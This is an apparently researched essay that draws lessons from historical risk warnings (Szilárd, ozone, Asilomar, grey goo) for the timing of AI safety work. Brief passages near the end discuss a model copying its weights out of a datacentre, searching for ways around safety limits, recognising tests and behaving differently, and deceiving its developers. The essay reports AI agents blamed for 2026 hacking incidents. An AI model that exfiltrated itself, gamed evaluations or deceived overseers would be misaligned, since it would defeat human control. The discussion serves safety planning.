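Grace took a narrower approach. She asked which features make efforts to prepare for AI look unlikely to succeed, and then looked for past efforts that shared them. Grace took the list from a conversation with Alexander Berger of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities:

1. Novelty: the danger is unlike earlier problems.
2. Low scientific concern: well-qualified scientists are mostly not worried.
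3. Complex prediction: the forecast depends on more than simple physics.
4. Specific solution: the remedy is of little use if the danger doesn't arrive.
5. Little feedback: people get one attempt and can't learn from repeated failures.
6. Early action: work begins at least fifteen years before people expect the danger.

These six are handicaps, not signs of good judgement. An effort that succeeded despite all six would show that such work can succeed. If nobody could find such a success, either such efforts fail or people rarely make them.

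Asilomar clearly lacked two of the handicaps, because leading scientists ran the conference and the experiments they feared were already possible. Grace judged that it had most of the others to some degree. She points out that people can get feedback without risking the disaster itself if they can measure something closely tied to it. She found no strong example of this from the time of the conference. The mouse experiments with polyoma provided one four years later.

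### Szilárd's secret patent

The closest match Grace found was a British patent that the physicist Leó Szilárd filed in 1934 on the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more reactions. Amendments that summer described a chain carried by uncharged particles, the minimum amount of material it would need, and its possible use in explosives. Szilárd did not yet know about fission, the process that would make a bomb work, because nobody discovered it until late 1938.

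Leo Szilard asked the British War Office to keep his patent secret, but it refused. The Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936, after he explained that the process could lead to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, a page from a research group that studies the future of AI, compares the patent with the six criteria. Nuclear weapons were a new kind of risk, and most physicists took little interest in the danger for at least five years. The forecast was complicated, and there was little chance to learn by trial and error. Keeping the patent secret had few uses besides reducing the risk. The bomb came eleven years after the patent, less than the fifteen years in the criteria, but Szilárd may have expected it to take longer.

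Sinick had dismissed the same case because he thought it obvious that so much energy could be destructive and that a Jewish refugee would want to keep it from the Nazis. His argument is reasonable for the decision to keep the patent secret, but that decision was obvious only to someone who already believed a chain reaction was possible, and hardly anyone else did.

According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study of Szilárd, his patent neither hid the idea nor brought it to the military's attention, and it isn't clear which he wanted. He had more success in 1939 and 1940, when he persuaded many physicists and journal editors to hold back sensitive results on fission. The secrecy largely broke down when Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist, published a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. That paper prompted several countries to start weapons programmes.

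MIRI concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. Szilárd correctly foresaw the hazard eleven years ahead, but his efforts became useful only about six years ahead, when other physicists could see the danger too.

### Scoring prescience

In AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa looked for more cases like Szilárd's. He collected 20 leads by searching the internet, asking colleagues and offering a reward, and spent about half an hour on each. He found too little information to score one lead, and scored the other 19 from 0 to 10 on each of Grace's criteria and on the severity of the threat. He then took a weighted average, in which how far ahead people acted had a weight of 20 out of 44 and lack of feedback had a weight of 10.

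| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| Szilárd (for comparison) | 7.24 |
| Fleming's warning about antibiotic resistance | 7.11 |
| Open Quantum Safe, encryption to withstand quantum computers | 6.80 |
| Nordic Gene Bank, a store of seeds | 6.74 |
| Preparing for geomagnetic storms | 6.74 |
| Fukushima nuclear plant | 6.74 |
| Swiss mountain defences | 6.60 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6.14 |
| Asilomar (for comparison) | 5.70 |

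No new case scored higher than Szilárd's, and Korzekwa found no clear example of a prescient action. The scores measure how closely a case resembles work on AI risk, not how well the work turned out. Fukushima scored near the top even though a tsunami overwhelmed the plant's defences in 2011. *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book whose predictions failed, scored 5.99, higher than Asilomar.

The scores are also uncertain. Korzekwa's high estimate for a case was on average 80% above his low one. Alexander Fleming's second place is especially doubtful. Hospitals were reporting penicillin-resistant staphylococci in the 1940s, but Korzekwa credits Fleming, who discovered the drug, with warning of resistance in 1945, more than 20 years before anyone documented it. The survey's formula gives an action 9.6 for timing if it was taken 20 years ahead and 2.75 if it was taken at the last moment, so correcting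 the date could cut Fleming's total by about 3 points, to roughly 4.

The cases differed most from the usual picture of AI risk in providing more feedback. Even the Swiss, preparing for an invasion that never came, could watch other countries fight and see which equipment worked. AI Impacts suggests that either useful feedback is more common than people expect, or AI is unusual in providing so little.

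### The five tests applied

The table below gives our verdicts on the four cases. Ozone has two rows because the warnings about aircraft and about CFCs turned out so differently.

| Warning | Was the hazard real? | Was the mechanism right? | Was there useful lead time? | Did it change what people did? | Was the concern reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition | No | Yes | Yes, 3 years | Very little | Yes |
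| Ozone: aircraft | Barely | Partly | Probably too little | Research only | Yes |
| Ozone: CFCs | Yes | Partly | Yes, 6–11 years | Yes | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Not in ordinary experiments | No | A year or less, but enough | Yes | Mostly |
| Grey goo | Not as an accident | Unproven | Too much | Very little | As a question |

**Hazard.** Only the CFC warning described a danger that proved real. The argument that the atmosphere could not ignite is about as strong as a physical argument can be. Aircraft are rated "barely" because later models still found that a large fleet would cause a small loss of ozone. For recombinant DNA, the qualification refers to the exceptional experiments that the rules banned or confined. Grey goo remains possible in principle if somebody builds it on purpose.

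When a hazard turns out to be absent, it matters whether people checked the mechanism that would have caused the harm. Later physicists looked for a reaction more dangerous than nitrogen fusion that could ignite the atmosphere, and didn't find one. Both ozone warnings named real reactions but missed the ones on particle surfaces. With recombinant DNA, the feared route through the gut failed in the mouse tests. Nobody has built a free-living replicator, so its mechanism is unproven.

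**Lead time.** Three years was plenty for the ignition calculation. Estimates of how aircraft would affect ozone kept changing for almost thirty years, so a fleet would probably have been flying long before anyone had a stable answer. Governments had just enough time to deal with CFCs, but not enough to prevent the ozone hole. Berg only needed to postpone an experiment, so even a few months would have been enough. Replicators still don't exist after forty years, and a defence designed in 1986 would have been based on guesses about machines nobody could describe reliably.

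**Effect.** The bomb test went ahead, as it probably would have without the risk study, although a bad result from the study could have stopped it. Johnston's warning came too late to affect the decision on supersonic aircraft and led only to research. The warnings about CFCs and biology experiments clearly led governments to restrict CFCs and biologists to change their experiments. The grey goo warning caused much argument and perhaps helped bring about one British study.

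**Reasonableness.** Recombinant DNA is rated "mostly" because specialists in gut bacteria could have eased the fear of a K-12 epidemic sooner. Drexler was right to ask in 1986 what a self-copying machine might do, but by the time the public became alarmed, most specialists had turned to other questions. We should perhaps be suspicious of so many favourable answers in this column, because the people behind these warnings were able and left good records, which makes it easy to sympathise with their reasons.

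Of the five warnings, only the one about CFCs counts as vindicated.

### What went with good aim

The people who did best could usually name a specific mechanism. Teller named a reaction, and Molina and Rowland could trace a chlorine atom from a spray can to the stratosphere. Grey goo doesn't fit this pattern well. Drexler described his assembler down to the number of atoms and the seconds per copy, but no part of it existed, so nobody could test the steps. Pollack's fear about gut bacteria was wrong, but biologists could test its steps with real bacteria and mice, and they found the mistake within a decade. A detailed mechanism seems to help mainly when people can check its parts separately.

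Measurements also helped, most obviously in the ozone case. Lovelock's detector showed where the CFCs had gone, and the British record from Antarctica revealed the hole. The European Environment Agency notes that the scientists who found it were taking the measurements for another purpose. But the physicists at Los Alamos did well without the measurement they most wanted, because they could put an upper limit on how readily nitrogen fuses. Aircraft researchers made many measurements in the 1970s but did not think to include the surface reactions.

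Expert knowledge was valuable when it covered the doubtful step. Bethe and Konopinski understood fusion, and Johnston had measured the reactions that the aircraft specialists wanted to neglect. Asilomar fits this pattern least well, since it had many excellent molecular biologists but too few people who knew how bacteria cause epidemics. Molina and Rowland were new to atmospheric chemistry, but they knew how light breaks molecules apart, which was the doubtful step, and they could ask Johnston about the rest.

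People concentrated when they had to make a decision soon. The ignition team had to answer before the test, and Berg had to decide what to do next with his DNA. But the biologists at Asilomar faced an even more immediate decision and still misjudged most of the risk, and the swine flu committee did worse under the same pressure. People with a deadline produce an answer, but they may stop looking for evidence that could change it. Some of the apparent benefit of an imminent decision may also come from working on a technology that already exists.

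Work that was useful even apart from the danger kept its value best. The aircraft programme left behind rate tables and measurements of the stratosphere, and Asilomar taught biochemists to handle microbes safely. Ignition is again the exception. LA-602 had little use outside its own question, but it took few resources and gave a clear answer. General usefulness therefore limits what people lose when the aim is bad, but it doesn't improve the aim. Short, decisive projects need that protection less.

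We should be careful with all five patterns, because it is easy to find patterns in so few cases. If someone sorts four cases into successes and failures and then checks ten unrelated yes-or-no features, each as likely to be present as absent, the chance that at least one feature matches the outcomes perfectly is about 48%. The explanations above are more credible than a chance match only where the history shows how a feature helped, as it does with Lovelock's detector.

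### Why the cases cannot give a success rate

One of the four warnings was vindicated, but four cases are too few to estimate how often early warnings prove right. Even if they were a random sample of all early warnings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 80%. They are not a random sample, because this report includes them for being famous.

Counting only famous warnings can make the success rate look too high or too low. Imagine 100 early warnings, of which 20 are right. If half of the right ones become famous but only one in twenty of the wrong ones do, there will be 10 famous successes and 4 famous failures, a success rate of 71%. If instead the wrong ones are more exciting, and a quarter of them become famous but only one in twenty of the right ones do, there will be 1 famous success and 20 famous failures, a rate of about 5%. Ignition and grey goo probably owe much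 of their fame to how frightening they sound, so the famous cases could understate the success rate.

Sinick (2013) met this objection when he posted his list of cases online and asked for suggestions. A reader replied that many of the cases were known for their foresight or impact, so the ratio of successes to failures was "almost meaningless". Sinick thought that was too strong and said he was not simply counting. The reader seems right about the ratio, but also acknowledged that systematic differences between successes and failures could be interesting.

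A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. The 1994 book that treated ozone loss as a false alarm came out seven years after the Montreal Protocol, while the measures against CFCs were taking effect. Engineers who fixed computers before the year 2000 have the same difficulty showing that the danger was real.

Warnings that nobody heeded are the hardest to count, because historians have reason to look for them only if harm follows, as it did with asbestos. Many wrong warnings have probably been forgotten as a result, along with some correct ones about dangers that went away for other reasons.

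In a better study, researchers would choose the warnings before checking how they turned out. They could, for example, list every new technological danger that *Nature* and *Science* discussed in 1975 and follow each one to the present. The sample would then not favor famous warnings or leave out forgotten ones. This method would still not identify the harms that people had prevented. Each of those would require something like the simulations of a world without the Montreal Protocol.

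## 2014–2026: what the cases imply for the timing of AI safety work

The four cases are more useful for helping people who already take warnings about AI seriously decide what to do first than for judging how likely the warnings are to be right. They can also be used to check the general arguments about timing that Ord and several later writers have made with AI in mind.

### Ord's reasons to start early

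Nearsightedness was Ord's main reason for delay. Against it he set four effects that can make an early hour of work worth more than a late one:

- Course setting finds out which danger or approach deserves later effort. If people are about to spend ten years training specialists for the wrong danger, finding out after one year saves nine years of training, and finding out after nine saves one.
- Self-improvement gives a person or organisation lasting abilities that need little upkeep. A degree is worth more at the start of a career because there is more time to use it.
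- Growth produces more labour later. Money invested at a few percent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thinks an early hour spent persuading others to join could bring in a hundred later hours, until the people who are easiest to persuade have joined.
- Serial depth matters when research steps must follow one another. If a remedy takes eight steps of two years each, a hundred researchers who start two years before the danger arrives will finish only the first.

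Ord was least sure about serial depth, because his business examples covered a couple of years at most. The ozone case suggests a somewhat longer period, since DuPont expected to need about five more years for CFC substitutes its chemists had already found.

He then guessed at the sizes of these effects. He found it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that an hour spent on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. If both guesses are relative to the same hour of later work, early recruiting is more than a hundred times as valuable as early specific research.

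These guesses depended on a forecast from a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. The experts' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, while leading AI researchers gave 2050. Ord therefore expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. He recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade and more specific research in the decades after that.

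He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, wins academic respect for the subject, or stops a movement from becoming too abstract to keep its members. The ignition calculation would easily have qualified because, although it was specific research, it also showed the Manhattan Project whether the danger deserved more effort.

Ord's "next decade" ended in 2024, so on his schedule people should be moving towards specific research by now, even if no forecast had changed.

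### When nobody knows the date

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work aimed at AI that arrives "soon" (within 20 years) with work aimed at AI that arrives "later" (in 20 to 70 years). He started from the fact that AI might arrive much earlier or later than the median forecast. Many people will have had time to work on its dangers if it comes late, but only the people already available can help if it comes early.

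He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. In that case the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years helps about as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much when it joins the smaller effort. This gives

value of work for "soon" ÷ value of work for "later" = (P soon ÷ P later) × (N soon ÷ N later) × (R later ÷ R soon)

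where P is the chance that AI arrives in that period, N is how well people can aim their work today, and R is all the work that anyone will have done by the time it is needed.

Cotton-Barratt asked a few researchers at the institute for estimates. The median answers were 0.22 for the first ratio, 1.5 for the second and 10 for the third, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the early scenario is more than three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, even though AI is less than a quarter as likely to come soon as later.

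His second model assumes that early work attracts more work, so that both efforts grow exponentially. Adding 1% to an effort today then makes it 1% larger at every later date, so the number of years remaining no longer matters. The value of additional work depends instead on how much work each scenario has already received, because a small effort is easier to enlarge by 1%. The median estimate was that the later scenario had received three times as much. The ratio of the value of work on the earlier scenario to that of work on the later one is therefore 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about 1.5 times as valuable.

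Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and concluded, weakly, that people should pay more attention to AI arriving soon. The individual estimates varied too much to support a stronger conclusion. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest answers to all three questions and 153 with the highest. The formula is still useful because it shows what people would have to disagree about.

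He also suspected that people avoid work on early scenarios because they hate to look silly. If someone spends twenty years preparing for a scenario with a 1% chance of happening, the work will look like a waste afterwards in 99 cases out of 100.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) asked a similar question about money. They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and up to 35% in some cases, when the actual rate was at most 3%. But in most cases their best schedule was only 5–15% better than spending just the interest, so timing matters far less for spending in their model than Ord guessed it did for labour.

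Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines*, where his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, is 2038. That is close to the survey's 2040, although the definitions differ. But 2040 was 26 years away when he wrote the first essay, and 2038 was 12 years away when he wrote the second. Nearsightedness depends on how far off the danger is, so it should be a much smaller problem now, even for someone whose expected date has barely moved.

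His 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, and he thinks plans should allow for that whole range. A new book takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses it will still be the best about half the time after they account for the chance that it comes too late.

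But Ord also thinks AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today. This is Cotton-Barratt's point about diminishing returns, and he thinks it sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

What needs doing may also depend on when the danger arrives. The overview *timing of existential risk mitigation* gives the example of climate change. If climate change does great harm within a decade, the cause will probably be an unforeseen feedback, whereas later harm could come from the steady build-up of warming. Similarly, AI that became dangerous in 2028 would probably resemble today's systems, while AI that became dangerous in 2050 might not.

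### A break-even example

Suppose an hour of direct work now is worth a fraction *e* of a later, better-aimed hour, and *s* is the chance that the later hour still comes in time. The later hour is then worth *s* on average, so early work is better when *e* is greater than *s*.

Ord's guess puts *e* at 0.1. If *s*, the chance that the late hour comes in time, is 0.9, the late hour is worth nine times as much as the early one, and it makes sense to wait. If *s* is 0.05, the early hour is worth twice as much as the late one. The two are worth the same when *s* is 0.1.

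This version favours waiting too much, because it assumes that early work is equally poorly targeted whenever AI arrives. Work on today's systems should be more useful if AI becomes dangerous soon. If the early hour is worth 0.5 in that case and 0.1 if AI comes late, it is the better choice whenever *s* is below about 36%.

The late hour may also be part of a much larger effort. If ten times as much work gets done when AI comes late, every hour in that scenario is worth a tenth as much under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule. The early hour is then worth more than the late one whenever *s* is below about 85%.

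| What the example assumes | The early hour wins if the chance that the late hour comes in time is below |
|---|---|
| An early hour is worth a tenth of a late one, whenever AI comes | 10% |
| It is worth half if AI comes soon and a tenth if AI comes late | 36% |
| The same, with ten times as much total work if AI comes late | 85% |

Ord's forecast implies that an hour of work done five years from now has about an 80% chance of coming in time. That favours waiting under the first two sets of assumptions and starting now under the third. So someone who accepts all of Ord's points about nearsightedness could still reasonably start today if they expect the field to become crowded.

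Direct work is harder to justify against recruiting than against waiting. If an hour of recruiting brings in ten late hours, it is worth ten times *s*, and on the first set of assumptions direct work is better only when *s* is below 1%. But recruits need years of training, so their hours come later and are less likely to be in time.

### The situation in late 2026

Many forecasts of advanced AI now give much earlier dates, but they still differ by decades. They often concern AGI (artificial general intelligence), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Lee (2026) contrasts two of them in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The *State of AI Report*, an annual industry survey, predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. The median forecast from a Forecasting Research Institute panel is 2050, for AI that outperforms top experts across most non-physical work at no more than five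 times the cost of a person. The missing definition may explain part of the gap.

Individual forecasters have also revised their estimates quickly. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away. By the following October he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it.

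The most discussed new evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

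These numbers are uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of the possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

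Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If they are right, safety work postponed until 2028 has at most a 65% chance of being done before AI reaches that ability.

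Their earlier forecasts are a reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the pace of progress they now infer from METR's report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He considers any plan equally bad whether it fails because the crucial events come in 2027 or because they don't. This seems right when one report can move a forecast by three years.

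Another change that affects how well researchers can target safety work is that AI systems now fail where people can see it. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Researchers who want to prevent such behaviour can now study real cases. But the ozone chemists also studied a real reaction and overlooked the one that did the most damage, so the failures people have seen may not be the ones that matter most.

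The second is that AI now does some of the research. At Anthropic it works mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Safety research may gain less from this help than the rest of AI research does. METR's estimate of the speed-up relies on tasks whose results are easy to check. Answers are much harder to check for some safety questions, such as how a model would behave if it had a real chance to seize power.

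### What carries over from each case

The ignition calculation could be done early because it needed only an upper limit, which could be derived from physics. The most similar AI work is worst-case analysis, in which researchers look for limits that hold however clever the system is. For example, if a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) filled 1,000 gigabytes and the building's outgoing connection carried 1 gigabyte a day, the model would need 1,000 days to copy itself out. An engineer could calculate this before the model was trained.

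A limit like this can fail as the Castle Bravo prediction did, because the calculation left something out. The model might compress its weights tenfold and need only 100 days, or find a second connection. An omission is also more dangerous than it was in 1945, because a capable AI, unlike nitrogen nuclei, might search for a way around the calculation. It therefore makes sense to work out such limits early but to leave the final safety case until people can attack the actual system.

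The British observers at Halley Bay could show that ozone had fallen because they had started measuring it decades earlier. METR likewise needed scores for older models before it could say that progress had doubled. AI is easier to measure in one respect, because developers can store an old model and test it again, whereas nobody can now measure the ozone of 1957.

In other respects, AI is harder to measure than ozone. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas measuring ozone does not change it. Benchmarks also stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. The most important measurements may be private, which would leave a gap in the public evidence similar to the one the ozone models had at the poles. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had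 hardly sped up, apart from one jump, but that unreleased models rule this out.

The treaty on CFCs also worked without a precise diagnosis, because it cut the source of the chlorine. Slowing AI development might likewise help without one, by giving people more time to deal with several possible dangers. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The comparison is weakest on cost, because CFC sprays had cheap substitutes and nothing cheap would replace what people hope to gain from powerful AI.

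Bostrom (2026) takes that downside seriously in a working paper that counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Such a pause would suit direct work, because researchers could examine the real system. But it would come too late if the system became dangerous first, and Bostrom warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

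The biologists at Asilomar matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and let most work continue. AI companies can take a similar approach in the near term by limiting what an agent can access, or by committing in advance to stronger protections once a model passes a stated threshold.

One such threshold is already in dispute. Anthropic's safety policy has a level for "dramatically accelerated progress", which roughly requires AI to have doubled the pace of research. The company has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this level. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in its study. A threshold is useful only if people can agree when a company has crossed it, so it is worth defining well early.

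Asilomar is a poor guide to enforcement, because AI companies compete with one another and have no common funder like the NIH. The NIH could also relax its rules over time, whereas AI developers start with fairly weak systems and make them stronger, so a safeguard that is adequate today will probably have to become stricter.

**Detailed scenarios.** Drexler's account of grey goo raised a good question, but it was a bad basis for designing defences because nobody could test any part of it. *AI 2027* is easier to check because it gives dates for a series of steps. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the speed-up due to AI is already five months ahead of the scenario.

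That supports the early steps more than the later ones. An AI system might speed up research on schedule and still never deceive its developers in the way a scenario describes. Designing a remedy for one particular deception is therefore riskier than developing a better way to detect deception in general, much as Freitas's nets for catching robotic dust were riskier than his satellites.

### What people can leave to later AI

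If AI will soon be able to do research, it may be better to let it solve some problems than to start on them now. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider when this makes sense. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They also discuss the view that people need only make superintelligence safe, because it can then deal with everything else.

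They accept this for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who looks for candidates by hand today will make a difference only until then. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now, because it will probably come late in the period of rapid progress, but they would still like a few people to be experts in it. The grey goo case supports both points, because it was too early to design defences and someone had to know enough to recognise that.

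Other problems can't wait, some because they will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a group of people might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or company, and would then have no reason to let a later, better AI restore the balance of power.

Some opportunities will also close. Countries are setting rules on autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last important space treaty has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. This is a good reason to take part in the negotiations, but also to be careful, because a mistake in a new treaty could last just as long.

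Institutions and people take time to change too. Negotiating a treaty can take years, and superintelligent advisers may not make it much faster. Political leaders and company directors usually hold their positions for years, so the people in charge at the crucial moment may have taken office long before it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's most interesting example is an agreement between rivals who don't yet know which of them will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. The expected share is the same, but the first 20% is worth much more to a country than the last 20%. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. The argument is sound, but the winner would also have to keep its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very difficult to make such promises credible.

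Some advocates of early AI safety work think that much of the preparation they recommend would waste little if it turned out to be unnecessary. They compare it to home insurance, which people can't buy once the house is on fire. This argument is more convincing for money than for people, because a skilled researcher who spends five years preparing for the wrong problem loses time they could have spent on the right one.

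People can also work now to make later AI more helpful by collecting data, writing clear research questions and arranging for governments to use AI securely. The break-even example shows why this could be valuable. Suppose that AI systems will eventually be able to do the equivalent of 10 million hours of safety research, but might not do it in time. Raising the chance that they do by one in a million adds ten hours on average. Diminishing returns would make the true gain smaller, but an early hour of this work could still easily be worth more than an early hour of direct research.

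Safety research is the hardest thing to leave to later AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss handing problems to a superintelligence that is already aligned, so aligning it has to come first. Weaker systems could help align it, and at Anthropic they already assist with research. But Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, which would be the first system able to take over the whole job.

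How much work people can safely hand over to an AI depends on whether they can check the results. If an untrusted AI produces a mathematical proof, a simple program can check each step, so the AI's goals don't matter. But if it reports that its successor is safe to release, people may have no such test, and they would need to know that the first system was trustworthy before relying on its answer.
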